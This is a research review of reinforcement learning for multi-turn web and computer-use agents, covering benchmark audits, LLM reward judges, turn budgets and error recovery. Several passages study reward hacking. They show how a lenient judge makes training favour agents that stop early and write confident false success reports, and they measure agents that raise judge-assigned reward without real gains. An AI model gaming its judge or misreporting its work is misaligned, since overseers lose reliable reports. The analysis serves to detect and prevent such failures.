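*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) examined missed successes on the 165 test tasks that Wei and colleagues had used for WebAgent-R1. GPT-5.5 attempted every task once in each of four settings: with a limit of 15 or 25 turns, and with or without written guidance on the steps a task usually requires. In every setting, it kept a structured record of what each action had changed.

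After the original checks scored the episodes, reviewers examined every failure. They changed a failure to a success only if the site's state, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request; a claim in the agent's own notes was not enough. They accepted equivalent answers in a different format, harmless extra text, a different order where the task specified none, and changes to the site that the checks had missed.

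| Setting | Successes by the original checks | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 turns | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| 15 turns, with guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| 25 turns | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| 25 turns, with guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The reviewers found 47 missed successes, and counting these raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. In one episode, the agent correctly worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes, but the evaluator recorded an error because of how the agent formatted its final actions.

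These errors can change the conclusion of an experiment. Without guidance, the agent seemed to complete six fewer tasks when the limit rose from 15 to 25 turns, but after review the difference was only one. The number of missed successes also varied from 9 to 14 between settings that used the same model, so adding a fixed amount to older scores would not correct them. WebAgent-R1 led WebRL by only four tasks, which is less than this variation.

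The errors may also favour agents trained on these checks, because those agents can learn the answer format that the checks accept, while a general model has had no chance to. WebAgent-R1 beat OpenAI's o3 by nine tasks, and the checks missed at least that many successes in each of the four audited settings. Some of that lead could reflect formatting, although the audit covered neither system.

The corrected scores may be too high, however, because the reviewers examined only episodes that the checks had rejected, so they could raise a score but never lower it. In Lù and colleagues' study, experts judged 21% of the WebArena episodes that the checks accepted to be failures. If the same share applied to the 51 accepted episodes in the last setting, about 11 would be false successes, almost cancelling the 12 that the reviewers added. The audit is good evidence that the checks misjudge individual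 episodes, but weaker evidence that they underestimate the overall success rate.

### When half of the rewards are false

Let $p$ be the agent's real success rate, $f$ the share of failures that a judge accepts, and $m$ the share of successes that it misses. The share of positive rewards that are false is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + (1-m)p}.$$

Suppose the judge misclassifies 10% of successes and 10% of failures. If 10 of 100 episodes succeed, it accepts nine of them and nine of the 90 failures, so half of the positive rewards are false. If 50 succeed, it accepts 45 successes and five failures, so only a tenth of the positive rewards are false.

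Errors that strike at random do not change what the agent learns on average. The average reward is $f + (1-f-m)p$, which still rises with the real success rate, so the update keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its size. The cost is extra noise. If the noise in the update is proportional to the variance of the reward, the trainer needs more attempts to get an equally reliable update:

| Real success rate | False share of positive rewards | Attempts needed, relative to a perfect judge |
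|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 50% | 2.6 times |
| 1% | 92% | 15 times |

A judge's errors are rarely random, because some failures look more like successes than others. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of ordinary failures, but 40% of failures in which the agent stops early and writes a confident, false report. If the agent completes 10% of the tasks it genuinely attempts, those attempts receive an average reward of 0.18, compared with 0.40 for false reports, so training will favour false reports. If the agent could complete half of the tasks, genuine attempts would average 0.50 and training would favour them instead. Rare success therefore makes the reward more likely to favour exploiting the judge's errors, as well as making it noisier. The judge's error rate also rises as false reports become more common, so a rate measured before training may be far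 too low afterwards.

GRPO and dynamic sampling can make a judge's errors more harmful. OpenWebRL makes five attempts at each task. When all five fail, a perfect judge gives five zeros and dynamic sampling discards the group. A judge that accepts 10% of failures will accept at least one of the five about 41% of the time, and the group then stays in the batch. If the judge accepted one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5 each, so even an impossible task can train the agent to repeat a failed attempt.

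When an agent rarely succeeds, a judge does more damage by accepting failures than by missing successes. Rosset and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 140 episodes. The standard judge for the WebVoyager benchmark, which uses GPT-4o, accepted 45% of failures and missed 24% of successes. Their Universal Verifier accepted 1% of failures and missed 32% of successes. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, 84% of the positive rewards from the WebVoyager judge would be false, compared with 12% of those from the Universal Verifier.

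The Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and searches separately for side effects. A typical episode with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls. Even at 30 calls per episode, a training run with as many verdicts as OpenWebRL's would need more than a million calls.

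A cheaper precaution is to run the judge model several times and count an episode as a success only if every verdict is yes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) reports that the system ZeroGUI does this. If each verdict had a 10% chance of error and the errors were independent, requiring three yes verdicts would accept only 0.1% of failures and 73% of successes. But verdicts from the same model are not independent, since a misleading screenshot is likely to cause the same error each time.

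### Three judges for OpenWebRL

OpenWebRL's default judge was GPT-4.1. A typical training run called it 43,200 times, which cost about $545. To avoid this cost, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce GPT-4.1's explanations and verdicts on 12,500 episodes. The smaller model's verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on 89.8% of 500 other episodes from different stages of training.

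Agents trained with the two judges reached nearly the same average score, 68.4% with GPT-4.1 and 68.3% with the smaller judge. But the agent trained with the smaller judge scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, while the two were almost equal on Online-Mind2Web.

Yang and colleagues also tried Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge without training it for the job. The agent's training reward rose higher than with the other judges, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was much lower. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets better at earning the reward without getting better at the task, and the training reward alone would not have revealed it.

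The 89.8% figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. If GPT-4.1 accepts some kind of unsupported claim, a model trained on its verdicts will probably accept it too. On episodes labelled by Lù and colleagues' experts, the smaller judge had a precision of 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the episodes it accepted were failures. Yang and colleagues consider this a lower bound on its ability, because those episodes came from different agents and lacked the browser feedback the judge normally reads.

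The final scores also came from models, so they don't prove that the agent succeeded. GPT-4o judged WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini judged Online-Mind2Web. Using different judges for training and testing catches tricks that work on only one of them, and it would be hard to explain a 16-point average gain by tricks alone. But all three judges came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

The difference between the two 8-billion-parameter judges suggests that a judge should be trained on the kind of episodes it will evaluate. WebRL applies the same idea during training by updating its judge on the current agent's episodes. *CLIFT* (2026) instead turns a judge's explanations into reusable questions about particular pages, and stops relying on a question if it no longer predicts success. Keeping a judge reliable throughout a long training run is still an open problem, according to the survey.

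### A judge that looks for evidence

Showing a judge more of an episode can lower its precision. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 123 episodes in which a single screenshot settled the outcome. The judge always saw that screenshot, and as others from the same episode were gradually added, its precision fell from 56% to 45%. Adding images of pure noise did not have this effect, so the content of the extra screenshots, rather than the added length alone, seems to have misled the judge. This is a particular problem for multi-turn RL, where longer episodes produce more screenshots.

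SeekJudge divides the work among four agents, all run by one 9-billion-parameter model. The Condense agent describes what changed after each action, and the Ground agent identifies what the action hit, such as the button at the coordinates of a click. Their outputs form a written timeline. The Seek agent reads the timeline and, if it needs more evidence, chooses a screenshot and asks a question about it. The Analyze agent answers from that screenshot alone. After at most eight rounds, the Seek agent scores the episode on seven scales, such as how much of the task is complete and how reliable the evidence is, and classifies every turn.

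A small statistical model turns the seven scores into an overall score $S_i$ for attempt $i$. Each turn's class gives it a score $s_{i,k}$, and the reward is

$$R_i = S_i + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} s_{i,k},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of turns. The turn scores affect only the attempt's total, so every turn still gets the same advantage.

Wan and colleagues trained agents with this reward, with rewards from two other judges, or with the programmed checks of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. The tasks involved the Chrome browser, presentation software and the operating system. In testing, they scored every agent with the programmed checks, regardless of its training reward.

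| Training reward | Test success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed checks | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher on the test than agents trained with the programmed checks, with a standard error of about 1.2. This is surprising because the test is also scored with programmed checks. Training with the checks produced the best results on the training tasks, where Qwen3-VL-8B reached 56.2% with the checks and 48.9% with SeekJudge. Each type of task had at most 24 training tasks, so the agents trained with the checks may have overfitted. SeekJudge's partial credit may also have helped, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because UI-TARS scored 35.9% on the presentation tasks with a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge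 and 30.4% with the checks.

SeekJudge still relied partly on programmed checks, because Wan and colleagues fitted the statistical model for RL on about 1,000 episodes that the checks had labelled. When they replaced it with a version fitted without any episodes from these agents, UI-TARS still scored 36.5% on the presentation tasks. The only evidence for web agents comes from the Chrome tasks, on which SeekJudge led the checks by 3.5 points with UI-TARS and 6.1 points with Qwen3-VL-8B.

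The researchers also measured reward hacking by recording the verdicts of both the judge and the programmed check on every training attempt with Qwen3-VL-8B. Under CUAJudge, the share of attempts that the judge accepted rose by 30.1 percentage points, but the share that passed the checks rose by only 5.1. Under SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. Mistakes in the checks may explain some of SeekJudge's 4.2-point gap, but they are much less likely to explain CUAJudge's 25-point gap. In a separate comparison that used OpenAI's Codex as the judge, a person reviewed 71 disagreements between the judge and the checks without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the judge in 48.

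SeekJudge can search only the screenshots from the agent's run. *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the application itself before writing its checks. On OSWorld, it marked 13.9% of failed episodes as successes, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary judge, but it gave no verdict on 22% of episodes. On a live shopping site, such a verifier could open the customer's order page after the agent finished, but it could not read the shop's database.

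### Blocked pages and changed judges

When a CAPTCHA blocks an agent, the user does not get the result and the episode has failed, even though the agent may have done everything right. Rosset and colleagues therefore give an outcome verdict and a separate process score. An agent that finds the right product and is then stopped by a login page fails on outcome but can earn full marks for process.

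Using the process score as a reward would avoid punishing the agent for blocked pages, but it could teach the agent to give up. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, an agent that clearly reports an obstacle and does not try another route gets full process credit. Leaving blocked episodes out of the update is safer. OpenWebRL can exclude episodes when its own infrastructure fails or the judge takes too long to respond. A CAPTCHA is harder to classify because the agent's own behaviour may have triggered it.

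Test scores involve the same choice, and it matters because site access problems accounted for about half of the OpenWebRL failures that Yang and colleagues examined. They report official scores, obtained using the CAPTCHA-solving browser service, and a second set that excludes blocked tasks. The two sets also differ in how the agent samples its responses and, in some cases, in the judge, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to blocking alone.

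Changing the judge can alter a score even more. Rosset and colleagues took finished episodes from two agents, Microsoft's Fara-7B and one based on GPT-5, and regraded them with the Universal Verifier.

| Agent and benchmark | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B, WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5, WebVoyager | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Fara-7B, Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% |
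| GPT-5, Online-Mind2Web | 62.0% | 48.6% |

GPT-5's lead on WebVoyager grew from 16 points to 33. The judges disagree by different amounts for different agents, so no simple conversion makes their scores comparable. This also limits comparisons between releases, such as the first MolmoWeb and MolmoWeb 2.

The lower scores may be too low, because the Universal Verifier misses many successes. If it made errors on WebVoyager at the same rates as on the 140 labelled episodes, Fara-7B's real success rate would be about 55%, roughly midway between its two scores. To compare agents fairly, researchers would need to keep the full episodes, mark them all with the same judge, and have people check a sample of both successes and failures.

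Human verdicts are not an exact answer key either. In Rosset and colleagues' study, two annotators disagreed about the outcome of roughly a fifth of 106 episodes. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 of their verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. For example, one annotator had initially given credit to an agent that found the names of a set of neighbourhood maps but never gave them to the user.

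## What multi-turn training changes in the model's behaviour

A web agent's success can depend on different abilities: choosing a good next action, recovering from a mistake, and finishing a long task. When asked to buy a waterproof shoe, one agent might pick the right shoe straight from the results page. Another might open a mesh shoe, read the description and go back. A third might choose no better than the others but keep track of the required colour, price and sole for ten turns without stopping early. Success rates and outcome rewards do not distinguish between these abilities, so separate tests are needed to find out which ones RL improves.

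### Attempts and turns

Studies of reasoning models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, added a limit on turns. Their measure, pass@(K,T), is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each may take at most $T$ turns. To estimate it for a task, they run $n$ attempts with that turn limit, count the successes $c$, and compute

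$$\text{pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $K$ attempts that contain no success.

More turns let an agent use the result of one search to choose the next, which more attempts alone do not. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who the director is and then search for that person. One attempt may be enough if the agent can search twice, but if it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts give it little more than extra guesses.

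Zhu and colleagues used this measure to compare models before and after multi-turn RL. Their four main benchmarks, none of which involves a browser, were the grid game FrozenLake, programming with test feedback (DeepCoder-MT), function calls (BFCL) and database queries. With the full number of turns, the trained models beat their base models as the number of attempts rose to as many as 128. This held for GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, and also on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

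The lead depended on having enough turns. These are the pass@8 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO:

| Task | Full turn limit | Base, quarter of the turns | RL, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | RL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming | 10 | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL | 24 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
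| Database queries | 10 | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The RL model was ahead on all four tasks with half of the turns, but behind on all four with a quarter of them, including by 11.3 points on programming.

A low turn limit makes some tasks impossible for any agent, such as crossing a grid when the shortest path takes more moves than the limit allows. But this cannot explain the programming and database results. In those tasks the agent submits a complete program or query each turn, so a perfect agent could solve every one on its first turn.

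The test itself may explain part of the reversal. The prompt includes the number of turns available, which was always ten during ordinary RL. The model had learned to work with that many submissions, but was tested with only two or three.

### Better actions after a mistake

Zhu and colleagues next compared single actions. They collected situations from partway through episodes, half played by the base model and half by a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Each model proposed 16 next actions from every situation. In FrozenLake, a program computed the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In programming, the score was the share of unit tests the submitted program passed.

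They repeated the comparison after deliberately introducing an error. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In programming, a smaller model altered the code so that it passed fewer tests. They also let both models continue from the same errors to the end of the task.

| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the RL model's actions were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
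| The same, after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model's success after an injected error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| RL model's success after an injected error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

RL improved how the model responded when something went wrong. It did not improve the model's typical action, and the average action was slightly worse. The RL model was level with or behind the base model early in an episode, and moved ahead as the episode went on.

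Zhu and colleagues call their injected errors proxies, and these may differ from the errors an agent makes itself. They also ran a smaller test on BFCL with real errors. They took 191 partial episodes from both models that contained failed function calls, and gave each model one action to fix the problem. The RL model corrected 41.4% of the errors and the base model 27.2%. In one case, the RL model removed an unsupported argument instead of repeating the same call.

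The finding about ordinary actions calls for more caution, because the scores may undervalue some sensible ones. An agent with ten submissions can use an early program to see which tests fail. That program scores badly even if submitting it was a good way to learn about the problem. The exact values in FrozenLake are stronger evidence, but they assume perfect play. A short route beside the holes therefore gets a higher value than a longer one away from them, even though the longer route may be safer for an agent that sometimes misjudges a move.

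Training curves show the same split on programming, where the average reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 during ordinary RL while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. The researchers measured action quality on a fixed set of 512 situations from the base model's episodes, some of which the trained model may rarely reach.

This is a poor tradeoff for a web agent on tasks where a mistake, such as sending a message to the wrong person, can't be undone.

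### Small preferences that add up

To explain how the RL model can finish more tasks when its individual actions are no better, Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that it and the base model assign to the same text. On Terminal-Bench, they measured each action's negative log-likelihood under the base model, which is higher for less likely text. The RL model's actions averaged 12.20 and the base model's own actions 10.25, with a large overlap between the two. The base model could therefore plausibly have taken most of the RL model's actions.

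They then compared whole episodes using the log-likelihood ratio,

$$\text{LLR}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Training on old episodes uses a weight to correct for their having come from an earlier version of the model. With the base model as the earlier version, the logarithm of this weight averaged about 228 for the RL model's successful episodes and 26 for the base model's. The difference was still 186 when episodes of similar length were paired.

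Small differences in the probability of each response multiply over a long episode, so the RL model can be far more likely than the base model to produce a given episode, even if the two differ little on any single response. Zhu and colleagues suggest that RL makes the model more reliable at combining plausible actions into a long, successful sequence.

The figure of 228 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The ratio covers each complete response, including the reasoning, which the comparison of single actions leaves out. A model that had only changed how it words its reasoning would therefore also get a high ratio. Any model also tends to assign its own episodes a higher probability than another model does. The figure of 26 is more informative because it shows that RL also raised the probability of the base model's successes, which fits the idea that RL makes existing good sequences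 more common.

### Training with a random turn limit

If ordinary RL neglects early actions because the agent can always fix them later, giving it fewer chances to fix them might help. Zhu and colleagues do this with BudgetMix RL, which sets each task's turn limit at random to 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full limit. All attempts in a group share that limit, the prompt includes the number of turns left, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets zero reward. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

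These are the pass@8 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, again with GRPO:

| Task | Ordinary RL, quarter of the turns | BudgetMix, quarter of the turns | Ordinary RL, all turns | BudgetMix, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 31.9% | 40.8% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| Programming | 31.5% | 45.5% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 10.5% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| Database queries | 27.0% | 33.1% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

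Across both model sizes and all three RL algorithms, BudgetMix added an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. With all the turns, it did about as well as ordinary RL or slightly better. It also stopped the decline in the quality of single actions, and on randomly chosen situations its actions were better than the base model's. (The step-by-step rewards described earlier had a similar effect in FrozenLake, but not on tasks without exact values for each move.)

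Much of BudgetMix's improvement under tight turn limits is a recovery of performance lost during ordinary RL. On programming, it scored 14 points above ordinary RL but only 2.7 above the untrained model. It also had an advantage because its training conditions matched the test. Still, it takes almost no effort to adopt, and a developer who does not know how many turns users will allow has good reason to try it. A web version would have to avoid turn limits too short for any attempt to succeed.

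### New abilities or more reliable ones

These results are relevant to an older dispute about single-turn RL. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with RL-trained ones across several model families and algorithms. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when both had many. The paper concluded that the base models could already produce the correct lines of reasoning, and that RL made these more frequent while losing some others.

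*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated sampling to find problems at the limit of a model's ability, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256. Because the teacher supplied reasoning that the model lacked, the result does not show that RL alone would have produced it.

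Zhai and colleagues argue that multi-turn tasks differ from single-turn ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions that required two searches of a small collection of paragraphs, using either GRPO or imitation of expert episodes. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new problems of each kind.

| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Base | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
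| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last kind of question, the base model did slightly better with one attempt, scoring 36.3% to the RL model's 33.5%. The RL model overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead was widest at 64. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the agent to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

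These counts are too small to support that conclusion. The RL model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a split that chance could easily produce. On mathematics, which neither kind of training covered, the imitation model gained five problems, while the RL model gained three and lost three. A problem that looks impossible may also be only difficult, because a model that solves it 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts about half the time. The contrast between RL and imitation is more convincing. On the dependent-search questions, the RL model solved nine that the imitation model missed and missed only one that the imitation model solved. Imitation reduced the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while RL raised it to 45.

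Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, meaning that RL makes the more useful of the base model's existing strategies more common. The pessimistic view of single-turn RL is similar, but over many turns reweighting is hard to distinguish from learning a new ability. Suppose a task needs 15 correct actions in a row. An agent that gets each one right 60% of the time completes the task about once in 2,000 attempts, so even 128 attempts give it only a 6% chance of success. If RL raises the 60% to 80%, the chance over 128 attempts becomes 99%. On a test this looks like a new ability, although the agent could already get each action right more often than not. In a one-turn task, the same rise would make no visible difference after a handful of attempts, because the agent would almost certainly have succeeded by then even without RL.

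### What changed in a browser agent

Yang and colleagues gave OpenWebRL's agents up to four attempts at each live-web task. The RL agent outperformed the base and warm-started models at every number of attempts on all three benchmarks, and its pass@4 was above 90%. The first MolmoWeb, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 60% on Online-Mind2Web with four attempts.

Four attempts are too few to show whether the base model would catch up with more attempts. Allowing several attempts also gives the judge more chances to mark a failed attempt as a success. Results also depend partly on luck, because a website may block one visit and allow the next.

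The agent's episodes also became shorter, falling on Online-Mind2Web from an average of 14.0 turns at the start of RL to 8.9 after 80 rounds. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues, whose trained models needed many turns to show an advantage, but part of the fall may reflect more successes, since failed attempts tend to run longer. If successes took 8 turns and failures 20, raising the success rate from 47% to 67% would cut the average from 14.4 to 12.0 with no change in how the agent worked. The turn limit may also have contributed. These rounds allowed only 15 turns, so an agent that took too long received no reward, and BudgetMix applies this kind of pressure deliberately.

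Wei and colleagues describe three phases in WebAgent-R1's training. The number of turns rose while the agent learned basic skills, fell as it refined them, and then levelled off.

OpenWebRL's episodes got shorter, but individual responses got longer, mainly at certain moments. Yang and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for phrases that indicate particular behaviours, such as "I've tried" for summarising past attempts or "CAPTCHA" for diagnosing what was blocking it.

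| Type of turn | Share of turns, before and after | Average tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises earlier attempts | 14.5% → 21.4% | 332 → 542 |
| Diagnoses a blockage | 14.2% → 23.7% | 273 → 440 |
| Contains none of the phrases | – | 282 → 325 |

Two other patterns, planning a retry and checking the task's requirements one by one, also became more common and longer. All four patterns were present early in training, so RL strengthened existing behaviours.

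The shares rise largely because episodes get shorter. Summaries of past attempts go from 14.5% to 21.4% of turns, but episodes shrink from 14.0 to 8.9 turns, so each still contains about two summaries. The number of turns per episode spent diagnosing a blockage also stays about the same. RL seems to have removed other turns while keeping these and making them more thorough. Longer summaries may be particularly useful to this agent because it keeps its past reasoning after the old screenshots are gone.

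All of this is consistent with better error recovery but does not measure it. Matching phrases shows that the agent wrote about an obstacle, not that it got past the obstacle. A proper test would give the base and trained agents the same failed click or wrong page, as Zhu and colleagues did with code, and compare what they do next. This would be fairly easy on a resettable replica of a website.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that imitating successful attempts is not enough to improve an agent. They trained two agents from the same warm-started model, one to imitate only its own successful attempts and the other with GRPO. The imitating agent's success rate in testing gradually fell below 30%, while the GRPO agent's rose above 50%. Unlike imitation, GRPO also makes the actions in failed attempts less likely. However, the imitation run also lacked dynamic sampling, so the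 use of failures may not explain the whole difference.

### More thinking or more turns

Reasoning training gives a model practice at working through a problem in text, which might also help it use a browser. Wei and colleagues tested ready-made models on WebArena-Lite without further training:

| General models | Success | Reasoning models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.9% | QwQ-32B | 22.4% |
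| GPT-4o | 13.9% | o4-mini | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o-Turbo | 17.6% | o3 | 39.4% |

The reasoning models did better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because OpenAI's models also differ in many other ways. The two 32-billion-parameter models are more alike, and their scores differ by only nine tasks out of 165. Some of the skill is also specific to websites, since a 3-billion-parameter model trained only by imitating example episodes scored 20.0%, more than GPT-4o.

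Wei and colleagues then changed only the instructions. One version asked the model to reason before choosing its action, and the other did not.

| Model | Success, without → with | Tokens per response | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2% → 6.1% | 139 → 142 | 6 → 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% → 8.5% | 43 → 39 | 7 → 11 |
| o4-mini | 15.9% → 36.9% | 56 → 57 | 5 → 10 |

o4-mini's success rate more than doubled and its number of turns doubled, while its responses stayed the same length. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that a web agent benefits more from longer interaction than from longer responses. But o4-mini reasons privately before it writes a visible response, and a count of 57 tokens can hardly include that reasoning, so the new instructions may have made the model think more as well as act more. Extra turns also do not help much by themselves, since Qwen2.5-3B used almost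 three times as many and completed only about five more tasks.

Long reasoning may leave the agent's choices unchanged. Wei and colleagues show the opening turns of two trained agents on one task, which is to find a shop's three best-selling products in January 2023. The ordinary agent notes in one line that it needs the reports section and clicks it. The agent whose warm start contained long reasoning writes a paragraph about the dashboard and the alternatives, then also clicks the reports section. On the next page, the agents again make the same choice, and the second agent's explanation is again much longer.

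In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen and colleagues compared more thinking with more interaction on 62 WebArena tasks, using a 12-billion-parameter model without training it further. To get more interaction, they asked the agent to check again after it declared a task finished. To get more thinking, they told it to wait and reconsider before each action, up to four times. In a third version, the agent proposed several actions at each turn and took the most common one.

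Checking again raised the success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. The other two methods added less than three percentage points for a similar number of tokens. Checking again appears to help more because the agent can gather new information instead of only thinking further about what it already has. In one episode, the agent had found the right address in an address book and stopped. When asked to check, it noticed that the task was to change the address, and pressed the edit button.

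A rise of five points is only about three of the 62 tasks, so the result is modest. Repeated checking also did harm on the map site, where the agent sometimes abandoned correct answers, and combining it with longer thinking brought no further gain. Some thought before each action is clearly useful, since asking the same model to reason before acting had raised its score from 14.8% to 23.8%, a larger gain than from any method added afterwards. The experiment suggests that once an agent reasons before acting, more turns are a better use of tokens than more thought.

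Allowing more turns improves an agent's results only up to a point. Wei and colleagues found that a higher turn limit in testing helped prompted, warm-started and RL-trained agents. Kalyan and Andrews, in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, also report better results with more turns for an agent that searches legal documents. But when Yang and colleagues raised the limit for their 8-billion-parameter agent from 30 turns to 50, its average score rose only from 68.7% to 69.2%. By turn 30, the agent had probably already finished most of the tasks it was going to complete.

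### Trying the same problem again

Single-turn RL may also teach habits that hinder models in multi-turn tasks. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) told models when a mathematics answer was wrong and asked for another. A single-turn RL model gave the same wrong answer five times in a row in about 70% of the cases it failed. Published models trained with four different RL algorithms all gave fewer distinct answers after training than before.

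They attribute the repeated answers to single-turn RL concentrating probability on a few answers. The chance that two independent samples agree is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. As RL lowers the entropy, repeats become more likely, unless the model has learned to change its answer in response to feedback.

Researchers trained models on multi-turn exchanges, allowing up to five answers per problem and replying "try again" after each wrong one. Correct answers earned less reward the later they came, and repeated answers were penalised. A 3-billion-parameter model then solved 88.5% of the test problems within five tries, compared with 79.7% after single-turn RL. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, which was not part of its training, it scored 85.2% within five tries, compared with 75.2% for the untrained model and 66.8% after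 single-turn RL. The MMLU result is easy to overrate because the questions have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer will reach the right one by the fourth try, whatever it knows.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They object that the earlier comparison favoured one model by giving it feedback while the other made only independent attempts. They trained two versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, one with single-turn training and one with multi-turn, and tested each with and without feedback, allowing eight tries. The two versions did about equally well with feedback, but the multi-turn version was clearly worse without it.

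They ran the test at a sampling temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. Eight independent attempts are then nearly identical, so the test without feedback measures little more than the first answer. This suggests that the single-turn model gave better first answers but gained almost nothing from being told that it was wrong, which agrees with Liu, Wang and colleagues. The multi-turn model caught up by correcting itself. Zhu and colleagues found the same trade-off in programming, where RL made the typical submission worse but improved the model's repairs.

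The reward probably affects the size of that trade-off. In two of Liu, Song and colleagues' three versions, a correct eighth answer received the same reward as a correct first one, so there was little incentive to answer correctly on the first try. In the third, the reward shrank with each try, to 63% for the second and 32% for the eighth, and most of the weakness in first answers disappeared. The "try again" models, whose reward also shrank with each try, did better than single-turn models even when given only one attempt.

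Liu, Song and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with complete information, of which mathematics is the clearest example. In these tasks, the feedback "Try again" only rules out one answer, so a model that reasons well has little to gain from a second turn. A web agent can get new information from a wrong choice. If it opens the page for the wrong shoe, for example, it can see that the shoe has a mesh upper.
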